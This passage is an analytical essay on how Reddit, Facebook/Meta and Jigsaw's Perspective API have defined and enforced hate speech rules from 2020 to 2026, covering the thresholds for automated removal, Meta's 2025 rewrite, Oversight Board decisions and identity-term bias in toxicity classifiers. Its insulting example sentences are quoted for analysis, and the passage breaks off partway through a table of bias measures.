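Reddit's rule did not specifically mention disgust, so these verdicts assume that calling a group "disgusting" promotes hate against it. The June wording has two columns because "majority" could mean either a numerical majority or a dominant group. The numerical column uses the population of the United States, where white men are well under half.

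| Group | June 2020, counting heads | June 2020, as probably intended | Replacement, July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | allowed | removed | removed |
| White men | removed | allowed | unclear |
| Black children | removed | removed | removed |
| Immigrants | removed | removed | removed |
| Chess players | allowed | allowed | allowed |

The replacement protects white men if its list of characteristics alone decides who is covered, but not if "marginalized or vulnerable" limits the list. Black children are protected throughout because Reddit had no combination rule like Facebook's. The sentence about chess players could still break the harassment rule if someone used it to drive them out of a discussion.

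## Facebook's 2020 change to automated removal

In October 2020 Facebook's software stopped automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. The written rule still banned these comments, and users could still report them. Reddit had publicly excluded majorities from the protection of its hate speech rule and withdrawn the exclusion within days, but Facebook told only a small group of staff about its change. The public learned of it in December, when the Washington Post obtained internal documents.

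The change came out of the "worst of the worst" project, or WoW, which aimed to focus the software on the most harmful hate speech. *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly, 2020) reported what the engineers had done. A year later, The Washington Post's *Facebook's race-blind practices around hate speech* (Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg, 2021) reported the research behind the change and the executives' response.

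### What the software was deleting

In mid-2019 Facebook began letting its software delete hate speech without sending it to a human reviewer first. The company measured progress by the *proactive rate*, the share of removed hate speech it found before any user reported it. According to Facebook's *Hate Speech Integrity-Related Announcement Highlights* (2020), this rate rose from 23.6% in late 2017 to 80.6% in the third quarter of 2019 and 94.7% a year later.

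A system can have a high proactive rate and still miss nearly all hate speech, because the rate leaves out posts that nobody removes. In September 2019 a Facebook employee cited company estimates that Facebook acted on about 2% of the hate speech on its platform, according to a leaked post described by Gizmodo Australia. At that rate Facebook would act on 20 of every 1,000 hateful posts. With a proactive rate of 80%, it would have found 16 of those 20 before a user did.

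The WoW researchers looked at whom the removed posts attacked. According to an internal document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the hate speech "subject to content takedowns" was made up of statements of contempt, inferiority and disgust about white people and men. Dwoskin and colleagues cite this as evidence about the algorithm, but the wording they report leaves open whether software made all the removals, and they note that the period the figure covers is unclear.

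The 90% figure probably doesn't apply to everything Facebook removed. Fox News reported that the company removed 22.5 million posts for hate speech in the second quarter of 2020, which is about 250,000 a day. When the software stopped deleting posts expressing contempt for white people, men and Americans, deletions fell by about 10,000 a day, or 4%. If nine in ten removals had been attacks on white people and men, the drop should have been much larger. The document may have covered a narrower set of posts, such as those from one country.

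Other evidence still suggests an imbalance. NBC News, in a July 2020 article that Elinfonet republished, described an internal chart comparing what the software removed with what users reported. Attacks on white people made up a larger share of the removals than of the reports. For attacks on Black, Jewish and transgender people it was the other way round. The 2020 Post article adds that the three derogatory terms the software removed most often were "white trash", a gay slur and "cracker". (NBC dates the chart to July 2019, the Post to June 2020.)

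The symmetric rule was one cause, since it counted "men are pigs" as hate speech, just like an insult to a minority. Such insults are also common and easy to recognise, so the software found many of them. Facebook had decided not to let the software delete many slurs, because it couldn't reliably distinguish an attack from a reclaimed use. As a result, the software could delete a mild insult to men but not some of the worst abuse of minorities.

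Facebook's 2019 policy slides recommended detecting less severe attacks as well as the most severe tier, to catch more of the abuse aimed at women. The April 2020 document suggests that detecting contempt and disgust mostly led Facebook to remove attacks on people other than women.

Black users had complained for years that Facebook removed their posts about racism. Lace Watkins, who ran an anti-racism page with 10,000 members, typed "wipipo" instead of "white" to avoid removal. Some of the removals were false positives, but others applied the rule correctly, so better software would not have prevented them.

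### What users thought was worst

In 2019 Facebook's researchers showed 75 examples of hate speech from the platform to more than 10,000 users in an online survey and asked how harmful each one was. Of the ten that users rated worst, five attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. Partly to prevent objections from the company's leaders, the researchers also visited white conservatives in Southern states, who largely agreed.

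The survey used real posts that differed in both severity and target, so the ranking alone can't show how much the target mattered. An identity swap, which changes only the group, would be a better test. NBC described other internal research that came closer to this, in which American users on both sides of politics found attacks on marginalised groups more upsetting than attacks on men or white people, even when the type of language was the same. Severity clearly mattered too, since a violent comment about white people was among the ten worst.

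User reports gave similar results. In 2019, 55% of the content that users reported as most harmful attacked Black people, Muslims, Jews or LGBTQ people.

### What executives rejected

In December 2019 the researchers were ready to present a proposal to company leaders, including Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, and Monika Bickert. They proposed that the software automatically delete hate speech against only five groups: Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people, and people of more than one race. It would still delete direct threats against anyone, and users could report everything else. The researchers hoped to add other vulnerable groups after retraining the software.

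Kaplan and other executives rejected most of this in February 2020 but approved the part that stopped automatic deletion of attacks on white people, men and Americans. Engineers announced that change in October. That summer, advertisers had boycotted Facebook, and its own civil rights auditors had called its policy decisions a "tremendous setback".

| Target of a contemptuous comment | Automatic deletion before | Researchers' proposal | Version adopted |
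|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | yes | yes | yes |
| Women, Mexicans | yes | no | yes |
| White people, men, Americans | yes | no | no |

Under the proposal, only the groups it named would have kept automatic protection. The adopted version instead named the groups that would lose it, so groups on neither list kept their protection.

According to three people familiar with the decision, the executives thought the proposal protected too few groups and would expose the company to criticism. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said the proposal would have reduced automatic removals of statements of inferiority about women or contempt for multiracial people. The second example is odd, because multiracial people were one of the five groups. Perhaps the software would have deleted only the most severe attacks on them.

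Staff also considered a political backlash. A policy executive had written a document for Kaplan warning that "conservative partners" might object because they regarded "hate targeted toward trans people" as an expression of opinion. The document does not show that this concern decided the matter. The official reason was a good one, because users had put attacks on women and Mexicans among the ten worst, and the proposal would have ended automatic deletion of most attacks on both groups.

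The version Facebook adopted was also limited because leaving up 10,000 more insults a day does not by itself help find racist posts that the software has missed. The change could reduce complaints about excessive removal, but protecting minorities better required better detection, which Facebook said it was also working on.

### Unequal harms and unequal thresholds

A symmetric rule can have different thresholds for different groups, and a short calculation shows when it should. Suppose the software estimates that a post breaks the rule with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of deleting the post is (1 − p) × C_FP, because the deletion is a mistake with probability 1 − p. The expected cost of leaving it up is p × C_FN. Deleting is better when the second cost is larger,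 that is, when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In this invented example, C_FP is 1. If a missed attack also has a weight of 1, the threshold is 0.5. If missing an attack on Black people has a weight of 9, the threshold for such posts is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If missing an insult to men has a weight of 0.25, the threshold is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The software would then delete a post with a 0.5 probability of being an attack if it was about Black people and leave it up if it was about men. Facebook did score types of attack by perceived harm, and ranked "Gay people are disgusting" above "Men are pigs", but the scores are not public.

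A low threshold also causes many mistakes. Among deleted posts with p just above 0.1, nearly nine in ten are acceptable. Many of these will come from the people the software is supposed to protect, because they often write about their own group. *Men Are Scum* (Van Zuylen-Wood, 2019), an account of Facebook's policy meetings, reports that in 2017 Facebook was removing posts in which LGBTQ users called themselves "dykes". In November 2020 Instagram, which Facebook owns, removed a post asking people to "Thank a Black woman for saving our country".

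Removals can also suppress political argument. In *Myanmar post about Muslims*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's decisions, considered a post from October 2020 that Facebook had removed. Facebook took one sentence to mean that Muslims had something wrong with them psychologically. The board had the post translated again and read it as a comment on Muslims' differing reactions to events in France and China. It ordered Facebook to restore the post.

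Only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold. The threshold is also 0.8 if missing an insult does 1 unit of harm and a wrongful removal does 4. This may be a better argument for treating posts about white people differently, because its premise is that deleting a Black user's post describing racism does a lot of harm, not that insults to white people are nearly harmless.

Neither set of assumed harms fully explains what Facebook did. "Men are pigs" plainly broke the rule, so a good classifier might give it a 0.95 probability of being a violation, and Facebook would still delete it at a threshold of 0.8. In this model, leaving it up makes sense only if missing it does less than about a nineteenth as much harm as a wrongful removal. Facebook may have thought the harm was that low because users could report the post. Or it may have thought that even a correct removal did some harm.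 Mary deBree, a member of the policy team, had told a 2018 meeting that the company didn't want to silence people who were drawing attention to sexual assault. But that is an objection to the rule itself, which a new threshold doesn't change.

### Can users' ratings set the costs?

The case for using the ratings is that Facebook banned hate speech because of its effect on people, and users know more about that effect than engineers do. A company also has to decide how much weight to give the harm from missed attacks. If it uses a single threshold for every group, it assumes that all missed attacks do equal harm, which the survey gave good reason to doubt. Because white conservatives agreed with the ratings, they are harder to dismiss as the opinion of one political side.

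The argument against this is that a ranking doesn't show how much worse one post is than another. In the invented figures above, a missed attack on Black people is 36 times as bad as a missed insult to men, and no ranking could establish that number. The survey was also about the harm of hateful posts, so it doesn't measure the harm of removing acceptable ones.

A more serious problem with averaging users' opinions is that most of the people who rate an attack on a small minority don't belong to it, and where the minority is widely despised they may see little harm in the attack. Van Zuylen-Wood notes that many users don't regard abuse of persecuted minorities as hate speech, which is one reason such abuse is hard to find. Ratings happened to favour marginalised groups in Facebook's American research, but in a country where most users are hostile to a minority, the same method could raise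 the threshold for removing attacks on it.

Mchangama and colleagues object that Facebook's change, like Reddit's rule, ignored differences between countries. In July 2020 a Facebook spokeswoman had told NBC that the company was not changing its policies because it was "very difficult to parse out who is privileged and who is marginalized globally". The October change avoided part of this problem by singling out only three groups, but it still applied an American view of white people and men to a worldwide service.

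The ratings are good evidence that a missed attack on Black people usually does more harm than a missed insult to men, at least in the United States. That supports a lower threshold for deleting attacks on Black people, but it doesn't show how much lower it should be or justify ending automatic deletion of insults to men.

### The same rule, enforced differently

Facebook had considered writing the asymmetry into its rule during its earlier debate over gender. Working groups studied 6,800 examples of gendered hate speech for that debate. DeBree said that it was easy to find reasons to defend "men are disgusting", but that it felt wrong to allow "gay men are disgusting" or "Chinese men are disgusting". Bickert didn't want a policy that applied to everybody "except for men".

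Changing the software let Facebook avoid defending such an exception in public. The Future of Free Speech's *Case 2020-003-FB-UA* (2021) quotes the definition in force in late 2020, which lists characteristics such as race and gender and doesn't single out any group. A man who reported "men are pigs" was still entitled to have it removed. If the written rule had allowed attacks on men, a reviewer would have had to reject his report.

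In practice, though, the difference may have been small. Facebook found nearly 95% of the hate speech it removed in the third quarter of 2020 before anyone reported it, and users seldom reported attacks on white people. Most of the comments the software now ignored therefore probably stayed up.

The arrangement also made the policy harder to criticise, because users could read the rule but not the thresholds. Even the civil rights auditors Facebook had hired did not see the WoW findings. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, said the company had told her it did not record which groups hate speech targeted.

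Facebook did not publish figures that would show whether the change helped minorities. It reported that hate speech fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the third quarter of 2020 to 0.03% by late 2021, but those figures combine attacks on all groups.

### The five test sentences

"Disgusting" was a Tier 2 attack in 2020. The last column assumes that the software recognised the sentence with enough confidence to act.

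| Group | Violates the written rule, late 2020 | Removed automatically after October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | yes | yes |
| White men | yes | no, only after a report |
| Black children | yes | probably |
| Immigrants | no | no |
| Chess players | no | no |

The March 2020 provision on age covered Black children, but Facebook's rules still protected immigrants only from Tier 1 attacks. The conclusion about white men assumes that a group combining two low-sensitivity groups is also low-sensitivity. Facebook did not say how its software treated groups such as Black men, which combine a group on the low-sensitivity list (men) with one the project was meant to protect (Black people).

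## Meta's 2025 rewrite and the Oversight Board's response

On 7 January 2025 Meta renamed its hate speech policy "Hateful Conduct" and began to allow many insults that it had removed from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It kept the same list of protected characteristics but shortened the list of prohibited attacks. It now allows some attacks based on one characteristic but not another. For example, users may call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their race or religion.

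Unlike Facebook's 2020 change to its software, the 2025 policy treats groups unequally through exceptions that anyone can read.

### Exceptions for particular characteristics

As before, Meta protects immigrants only from the most severe attacks (Tier 1). The table applies its text to some common attacks.

| Attack | Race, ethnicity, national origin, caste, religion, disability, serious disease | Sex, gender identity | Sexual orientation | Immigration status |
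|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing them to animals or germs | banned | banned | banned | banned |
| Calling them terrorists or sexual predators | banned | banned | banned | banned |
| Calling them thieves | banned | banned | banned | allowed |
| Calling them stupid or ugly | banned | banned | banned | allowed |
| Calling them mentally ill | banned | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| "No X allowed!" | banned | banned | banned | allowed |
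| Arguing for keeping them out of military, police or teaching jobs | banned | allowed | allowed if based on religious belief | allowed |
| Arguing for keeping them out of restrooms or sports leagues | banned | allowed | banned | allowed |
| "I hate X" | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Some of these permissions existed before the rewrite. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), Meta's internal guidance already allowed calls to exclude people from sports by gender. It also allowed calls to exclude them from bathrooms, but only when a post reached the company's specialist teams. The rewrite published both exceptions and let ordinary reviewers apply the one on bathrooms.

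In practice, the exception for mental illness mainly removes protection from transgender and gay people. It covers allegations "based on gender or sexual orientation", so users may also say that straight people are mentally ill and, on a literal reading, that women or men are. But few people want to call anyone mentally ill for being straight, and Meta justifies the exception by citing "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality".

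### Which comparisons Meta dropped

Press accounts differed on which dehumanising comparisons Meta had stopped prohibiting, partly because the company moved some of them instead of deleting them. A screenshot in The Independent showed the comparison of Black people to farm equipment crossed out, with a caption explaining that it reappeared under another bullet point. Meta's change log settles the question for the public text:

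| Comparison | Before 7 January 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, other animals, bacteria, viruses | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Savages, devils, monsters | Tier 1 | Tier 1 |
| Black people as farm equipment | Tier 1 | Tier 1, as a "harmful stereotype" |
| Filth | Tier 1 | no longer in Tier 1; "dirtiness" is a Tier 2 insult |
| Faeces | Tier 1 | deleted |
| Diseases such as cancer | Tier 1 | deleted |
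| Women as household objects or property | Tier 1 | deleted |
| Transgender or non-binary people as "it" | Tier 1 | deleted |

Moderators work from longer internal rules, so a comparison deleted from the public text may still be banned. The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) reported on training materials that treat comparisons to filth or faeces as insults, which break the rules only when they target a protected group. Meta marked "Immigrants are grubby, filthy pieces of shit" as allowed. In 2017 users could call migrants "filthy" but not "filth", which is now apparently allowed too.

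Meta also marked "Mexican immigrants are trash!" as allowed but "Hispanics are as dirty as the ground we walk on" as prohibited. Adding immigration status to a protected nationality seems to lower the protection, as it did under Facebook's 2017 rule for combining traits. Occupations keep some protection when combined with a protected trait, so Meta might remove an insult to Mexican lawyers but leave up the same insult to Mexican immigrants.

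Other examples are harder to reconcile. Meta told moderators to remove "Black people are all drug dealers" but allow "Japanese are all Yakuza", although both accuse an entire protected group of crime. The reason may be that Meta had deleted membership of criminal organisations from its public list of examples. Moderators were also told to allow "Migrants are no better than vomit" but remove "Muslims make me want to throw up". After the article appeared, Meta said that one example, which allowed a slur for transgender people beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl, was a mistake. The materials are good evidence of what Meta told its moderators, but evidently the company did not intend all of it.

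### The free expression argument

Zuckerberg (2025), in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, presented the changes as a return to the company's "roots around free expression". He said governments and the established media had pushed for more censorship for years. Joel Kaplan, Meta's global policy chief, argued that users should be able to say what people may say "on TV or the floor of Congress". FIRE, an American free speech group, said the changes closely matched its own recommendations. Inserra (2025), in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, welcomed the looser rules and the effort to reduce moderation mistakes.

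Kaplan's argument works well for calls for exclusion. Legislatures vote on who may use which bathroom or serve in which military role, and a platform that removes one side's position interferes in that debate. The argument works less well for insults, because people can oppose a policy on transgender athletes without calling the athletes mentally ill. Meta could reply that some speakers sincerely believe that being transgender is a disorder, so banning the insult also bans their position. But Meta does not allow every sincere belief. It still bans comparisons of protected groups' intelligence unless the speaker offers support for them, while it lets users call transgender people mentally ill without any support.

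The exception also favours one side of some arguments. A Christian may tell a transgender user that transgender people are mentally ill, but the transgender user may not say the same of Christians, because the exception does not cover religious affiliation. The user would have to attack Christianity itself. Justice Scalia made a similar objection to the St. Paul ordinance, and this objection weakens Meta's claim that it is simply allowing more speech.

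Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, told The Intercept that it was "a farce and a lie" to call the new rules more neutral than the old ones. She also said that many of the old lines existed because hate speech often leads to real-world conduct. The rewrite deleted a sentence in which Meta had given a similar reason, that hate speech creates an environment of intimidation and may promote offline violence. Schneider (2025) wrote in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* that every mention of offline violence was gone, but one remains in Meta's definition of harmful stereotypes.

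The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, changed its mind about Meta's changes within days. At first it was encouraged that Meta had admitted the mistakes of automated moderation, some of which had suppressed LGBTQ content. After reading the new rules, EFF said it had been wrong to respond to what was "essentially a marketing video". The two responses are compatible, since automated moderation can wrongly remove a minority's posts while the rules allow too much abuse of that minority.

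Some of the loosening applies equally to all groups and may help people whom the old rule silenced. Meta now allows "I don't care for white people", and a woman who writes "I hate men" after an assault no longer breaks the rule. Dropping the ban on contempt was more honest than quietly not enforcing it, as Facebook had done in 2020, but the change also allows "I hate" followed by the name of any minority.

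### Less automatic detection

On the same day, Meta announced that it would reduce automated detection of "less severe policy violations" and rely more on users to report ordinary insults. The Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that enforcement "could be halted" in 97% of key areas, including hate speech. The 97% figure describes how much the change might affect, not how much enforcement fell.

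Relying on user reports probably also changes which attacks Meta acts on. Attacks on minorities had made up a larger share of the attacks that Facebook's users reported than of those its software removed, so a system based on reports might devote more of its effort to them. But it would do little about abuse in groups whose members all approve of it, because they are unlikely to report it.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that users produced in a quarter of 2025. The rate stayed about the same in the last quarter, except for a brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. The 0.1% is a share of all content, most of which nobody would consider removing. In a quarter with 200 billion items, it would allow for up to 200 million wrongful removals. It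 does not show what proportion of removals were mistakes, which would matter more to a user whose post was removed.

Meta also said that *prevalence*, the share of views that go to violating content, had held steady in most problem areas, and it did not describe hateful conduct as an exception. But Meta was comparing quarters after the rewrite, and a narrower rule lowers prevalence even when users see the same posts. Suppose that under the old rule 100 of every 100,000 views were of hate speech, and that 40 of those were of contempt that Meta now allows. Prevalence would fall from 0.10% to 0.06% on the day the rule changed. If it later rose back to 0.10% and the amount of contempt stayed constant, users would be seeing 40% more of what counted as hate speech under the old rule.

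### The two videos about transgender women

On 23 April 2025 the Oversight Board published its first decisions to take account of the new policy. They covered 11 cases, and the rewrite did not change the outcome of any of them.

Two of the board's cases involved American videos from 2024. In one, a woman films herself confronting a transgender woman in a university bathroom, and the caption describes a "male student who thinks he's a girl" and asks why "this" is tolerated. The other shows a transgender girl winning a state championship race, and its caption names the girl and calls her a boy. Meta left both posts up. The board found unanimously that neither broke the new hateful conduct rules, and a majority found that neither had broken the old ones.

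The old policy prohibited statements denying that a protected group exists. The majority held that saying someone only "thinks" she is a girl rejects that person's identity without denying that transgender people exist. It also found no call for exclusion, since nobody told the woman to leave or asked officials to disqualify the athlete. The minority thought the captions presented every transgender identity as a delusion and, read in context, called for exclusion. The minority's reading of the bathroom video's caption is persuasive, because someone who asks why a person's presence is tolerated usually means that it shouldn't be.

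Both sides applied the Rabat Plan's six criteria for incitement and reached opposite conclusions. The majority emphasised that the posts did not call for violence or discrimination and that the account's owner had no formal authority over anyone. It also argued that removing prejudiced opinions drives people to platforms where fewer users will disagree with them. The minority pointed to rising violence against transgender people and to the board's research linking the account's creator to harassment and threats. It thought waiting until violence was imminent would be too late.

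The athlete's case also tested a separate rule against harassment, which prohibits describing a private individual as the wrong gender. The rule protects adults only if they report the post themselves, which the woman in the bathroom had not done. Children do not have to report it, but Meta said the athlete had lost the rule's protection by becoming a "voluntary public figure", partly through an interview with a school newspaper. The board did not accept the interview as a sufficient reason, but the majority still considered her a public figure because she had chosen to compete at state level. The minority objected that this left a child to choose between giving up the sport and accepting harassment.

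The board also criticised Meta for announcing the January changes hastily, without saying publicly whether it had first examined their effect on human rights. It recommended that Meta identify and reduce any harm to LGBTQ people and report on its progress every six months. It also asked Meta to replace the word "transgenderism", which suggests that being transgender is an ideology. Meta must follow the board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its recommendations.

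Meta replied in a June 2025 update to its *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024) that it had assessed the risks before January and would "assess the feasibility" of the recommendation on human rights. It gave a similar answer about "transgenderism", adding that a clear explanation might have to include language some people find offensive. This is a weak defence of the word, because the board's suggested replacement, "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation", is just as clear.

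### Immigrants and the "less than half" rule

In *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025), a majority of the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove two posts. A Polish party had used a word for Black people that the majority considered a slur, and a German page had said the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Under Meta's rules, calling immigrants sexual predators is a Tier 1 attack, but Tier 1 does not apply to attacks on less than half of a group. The German page did not specify how many immigrants it meant, and Meta instructed reviewers in its internal guidance to leave up anything unclear.

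That presumption matters because people who insult a group rarely say how many of its members they mean. The majority recommended reversing it, so that "immigrants are gang rapists" would count as an attack on immigrants generally and a user who meant only some would have to say so. A minority thought this would burden people discussing crime and immigration, though adding "some" seems a small burden when the alternative is to call immigrants rapists without qualification. Meta agreed with the minority and kept the presumption, according to its *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2024, updated June 2025).

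Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the board is becoming more permissive towards discriminatory speech. The majority's reasoning about the two videos supports this, but the overall results are mixed. Of the nine posts that received full decisions that day, the board ordered five removed, including three that advocated violence during the British riots of 2024, according to its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*.

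### Monkey emojis and the training data

Meta kept its ban on comparing Black people to apes in the rewrite, but its systems still missed some clear examples. The Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026) concerned two posts from May 2025. One was a Brazilian video, captioned with a monkey emoji, that used a film scene about who owns a monkey to depict football clubs competing for young Brazilian players. The other was a reply to a video condemning racism, in which a user in Ireland looked forward to "some glorious fun" with people represented by monkey emojis.

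Meta's classifier classified the Brazilian post as acceptable and took no action on the Irish comment because it could not confidently identify the language as English. Twelve people reported the Brazilian post and 62 the Irish comment, but Meta did not prioritise either for human review. When users appealed, reviewers left both up. A routing fault had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese. Meta removed both in July, after the board selected the cases.

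Banning the emoji would not solve this. The board examined 150 of the most popular public posts containing it on Facebook and Instagram, and found that most were jokes or videos of monkeys. Some users used it to condemn racism, and others, who appeared to be Black, used it humorously about themselves. A classifier needs examples of all these uses, so the board recommended that Meta audit the training data for its hateful conduct systems and regularly add new examples in every language.

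Meta labelled this recommendation "Implementing in Full", but its April 2026 update to Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) mostly described what it already did. Meta said that it generally updated the data daily, using material from user reports, and would consider how to share "relevant insights" with the board in confidence. That promise falls well short of the board's request for detailed results from a first audit and a list of planned improvements.

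Meta had also begun using large language models to give a second opinion on posts flagged for removal. This can prevent false positives, but it cannot catch a post that the first classifier misses, as happened in Brazil. In its April reply, Meta said that it would use more advanced AI for enforcement because such AI adapts better to slang and new emoji meanings. It would also add posts that this AI had acted on to the classifiers' training data. The older systems could then learn to recognise new kinds of abuse, but they could also repeat the newer system's mistakes unless people check the labels.

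### The five test sentences

In late November 2026 Meta's policy still contained the word "transgenderism" and the exception for mental illness. It defined hateful conduct as "direct attacks against people" based on the same characteristics as before. Advertisers face a stricter rule that bans slurs even where ordinary users may quote or reclaim them.

The policy is inconsistent about disgust. Its introduction says that Meta removes "expressions of contempt or disgust", but the January rewrite deleted "vile, disgusting, yuck" from the list of prohibited attacks. The Oversight Board treats that list as decisive, so these words are probably allowed. A reviewer could still classify them as insults, since Meta's examples of insults, such as ugliness and dirtiness, are not exhaustive.

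| Group | February 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | removed | probably allowed |
| White men | removed | probably allowed |
| Black children | removed | probably allowed |
| Immigrants | allowed | allowed |
| Chess players | allowed | allowed |

Wording can change the result. Meta still prohibits saying that a protected group makes the speaker vomit, so it would remove "[group] make me vomit" about women, white men or Black children but allow it about immigrants or chess players.

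## Perspective API: a definition of toxicity that names no group

Perspective API has no list of groups to protect, whereas Facebook's and Reddit's rules start with one. Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, launched the service in February 2017 to help websites moderate their comment sections. A site sends Perspective a comment, receives a toxicity score and decides what to do with the comment. Users soon found that naming a group could still affect the score. The word "gay", for example, could raise the score of a harmless sentence.

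### Defining a comment by its effect

At launch, Perspective's definition covered rude comments that were "likely to make you leave a discussion", according to MIT Technology Review's *It’s Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet’s Toxic-Comment Detector* (2017). Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* uses "someone" instead of "you". An annotator could answer the two versions differently. A Christian annotator might not leave a discussion over an insult to Muslims, but might expect it to drive Muslim readers away.

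Perspective also scores narrower attributes, such as insult, threat and identity attack. The documentation of garak, a tool for testing language models, describes an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment targeting someone because of their identity. This attribute is the closest to hate speech, but its definition doesn't list characteristics either. In *Conversation—AI*, a presentation of Jigsaw's work, Vasserman gives the example "Shut up. You're an idiot!", which scored 0.9 for toxicity and only 0.2 for an attack on identity. A site concerned mainly with hate speech could therefore use the identity score. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers and found that some researchers had instead used the toxicity score to study hate speech, without mentioning the difference.

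With a definition based on effect, nobody has to decide which groups are marginalised. Its weakness is that the effect depends on the reader. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts made people spend less time on social media, which suggests that such posts keep some readers engaged. A post can hold most readers' attention and still drive away the person it insults, so the experiment doesn't refute the definition. But the definition should specify whose departure counts.

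The instructions to annotators made the problem worse. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Jigsaw's published definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion, but the instructions accepted either one. Under the looser version, a polite comment in which a man mentions his husband could count as toxic if an annotator expected hostile readers to leave. There is no sign that this happened often. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw audited the labels and found them accurate, so they were not the main cause of the classifier's errors.

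### Why the word "gay" raised the score

In 2017 Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" 87% toxic (Fortune, 2017). Vasserman lists other false positives, including "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" (0.82) and a plain definition of the word "Muslim" (0.46). In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) showed that toxicity classifiers treated "Some people are gay" as toxic but "Some people are straight" as harmless.

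Jigsaw's researchers traced the errors to the training data. In Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, the classifier learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. These figures also give the chance that a comment containing the word was toxic:

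P(toxic | term) = P(term | toxic) × P(toxic) / P(term)

About 9.6% of the comments in a test sample from the same source were toxic. The last column of the table uses that rate, and its figures are approximate because the published frequencies are rounded.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Comments with the term that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
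| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

In this data, a model that treated "gay" as a sign of abuse would be right more often than not. Ordinary tests did not expose this shortcut, because the test comments came from the same source and had the same imbalance. The shortcut failed when people typed in sentences about themselves.

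Google makes the stronger claim that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were toxic. The Wikipedia figures support this for "gay" but not for "black" or "muslim". A word can still raise the score when fewer than half of the comments containing it are toxic. A comment containing "muslim", for example, was about twice as likely to be toxic as an average one.

The classifier learned this shortcut from its training data, which mentioned groups even though Jigsaw's definition of toxicity did not. A classifier trained to enforce Facebook's symmetric rule could learn the same shortcut if most of its examples mentioning gay people were attacks on them.

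### Adding harmless sentences

Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms. They assumed that this text was non-toxic, and 99.5% of the 1,000 passages checked were. For each term, they added enough passages to bring the toxic share of texts containing it down to the average for all comments. They did this separately for comments of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short.

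Any extra training text might have improved the model, so the researchers trained a control model with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained the original, control and corrected models ten times each because results vary between training runs.

To test the models, the researchers inserted 51 identity terms into template sentences, producing 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They labeled "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" non-toxic for every group and "[identity] people are gross and universally terrible" toxic for every group, including white people and men. The templates thus applied a definition that names no group in the same way to every group.

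The researchers measured how well the models ranked comments using the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The correction barely changed the AUC on ordinary comments (0.960 before, 0.959 after). On the templates, the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.960, while the control model's fell to 0.946.

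They also measured how unevenly false positives fell on the terms. If FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPRₜ the rate for sentences with term *t*, the measure is

Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

The total gap between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate was 74.13 for the original model, 77.72 for the control and 52.94 for the corrected model. A single model's total across 51 terms cannot exceed 51, so these figures presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10. Balancing the data clearly helped, with little drawback, but most of the unevenness remained.

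Dixon and colleagues distinguish such bias from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, a classifier that scores harmless comments too high when they contain the word "gay" makes it harder to discuss gay people. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, those harmless comments may appear sooner than others.

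### Three measures of bias

In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues proposed three measures to expose errors that an overall average hides. The measures separate comments that mention a group (the *subgroup*) from all other comments (the *background*), and each is an AUC for a different selection of comments. "Positive" means toxic and "negative" means non-toxic.

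| Measure | Toxic comments from | Non-toxic comments from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | the classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments that mention the group |
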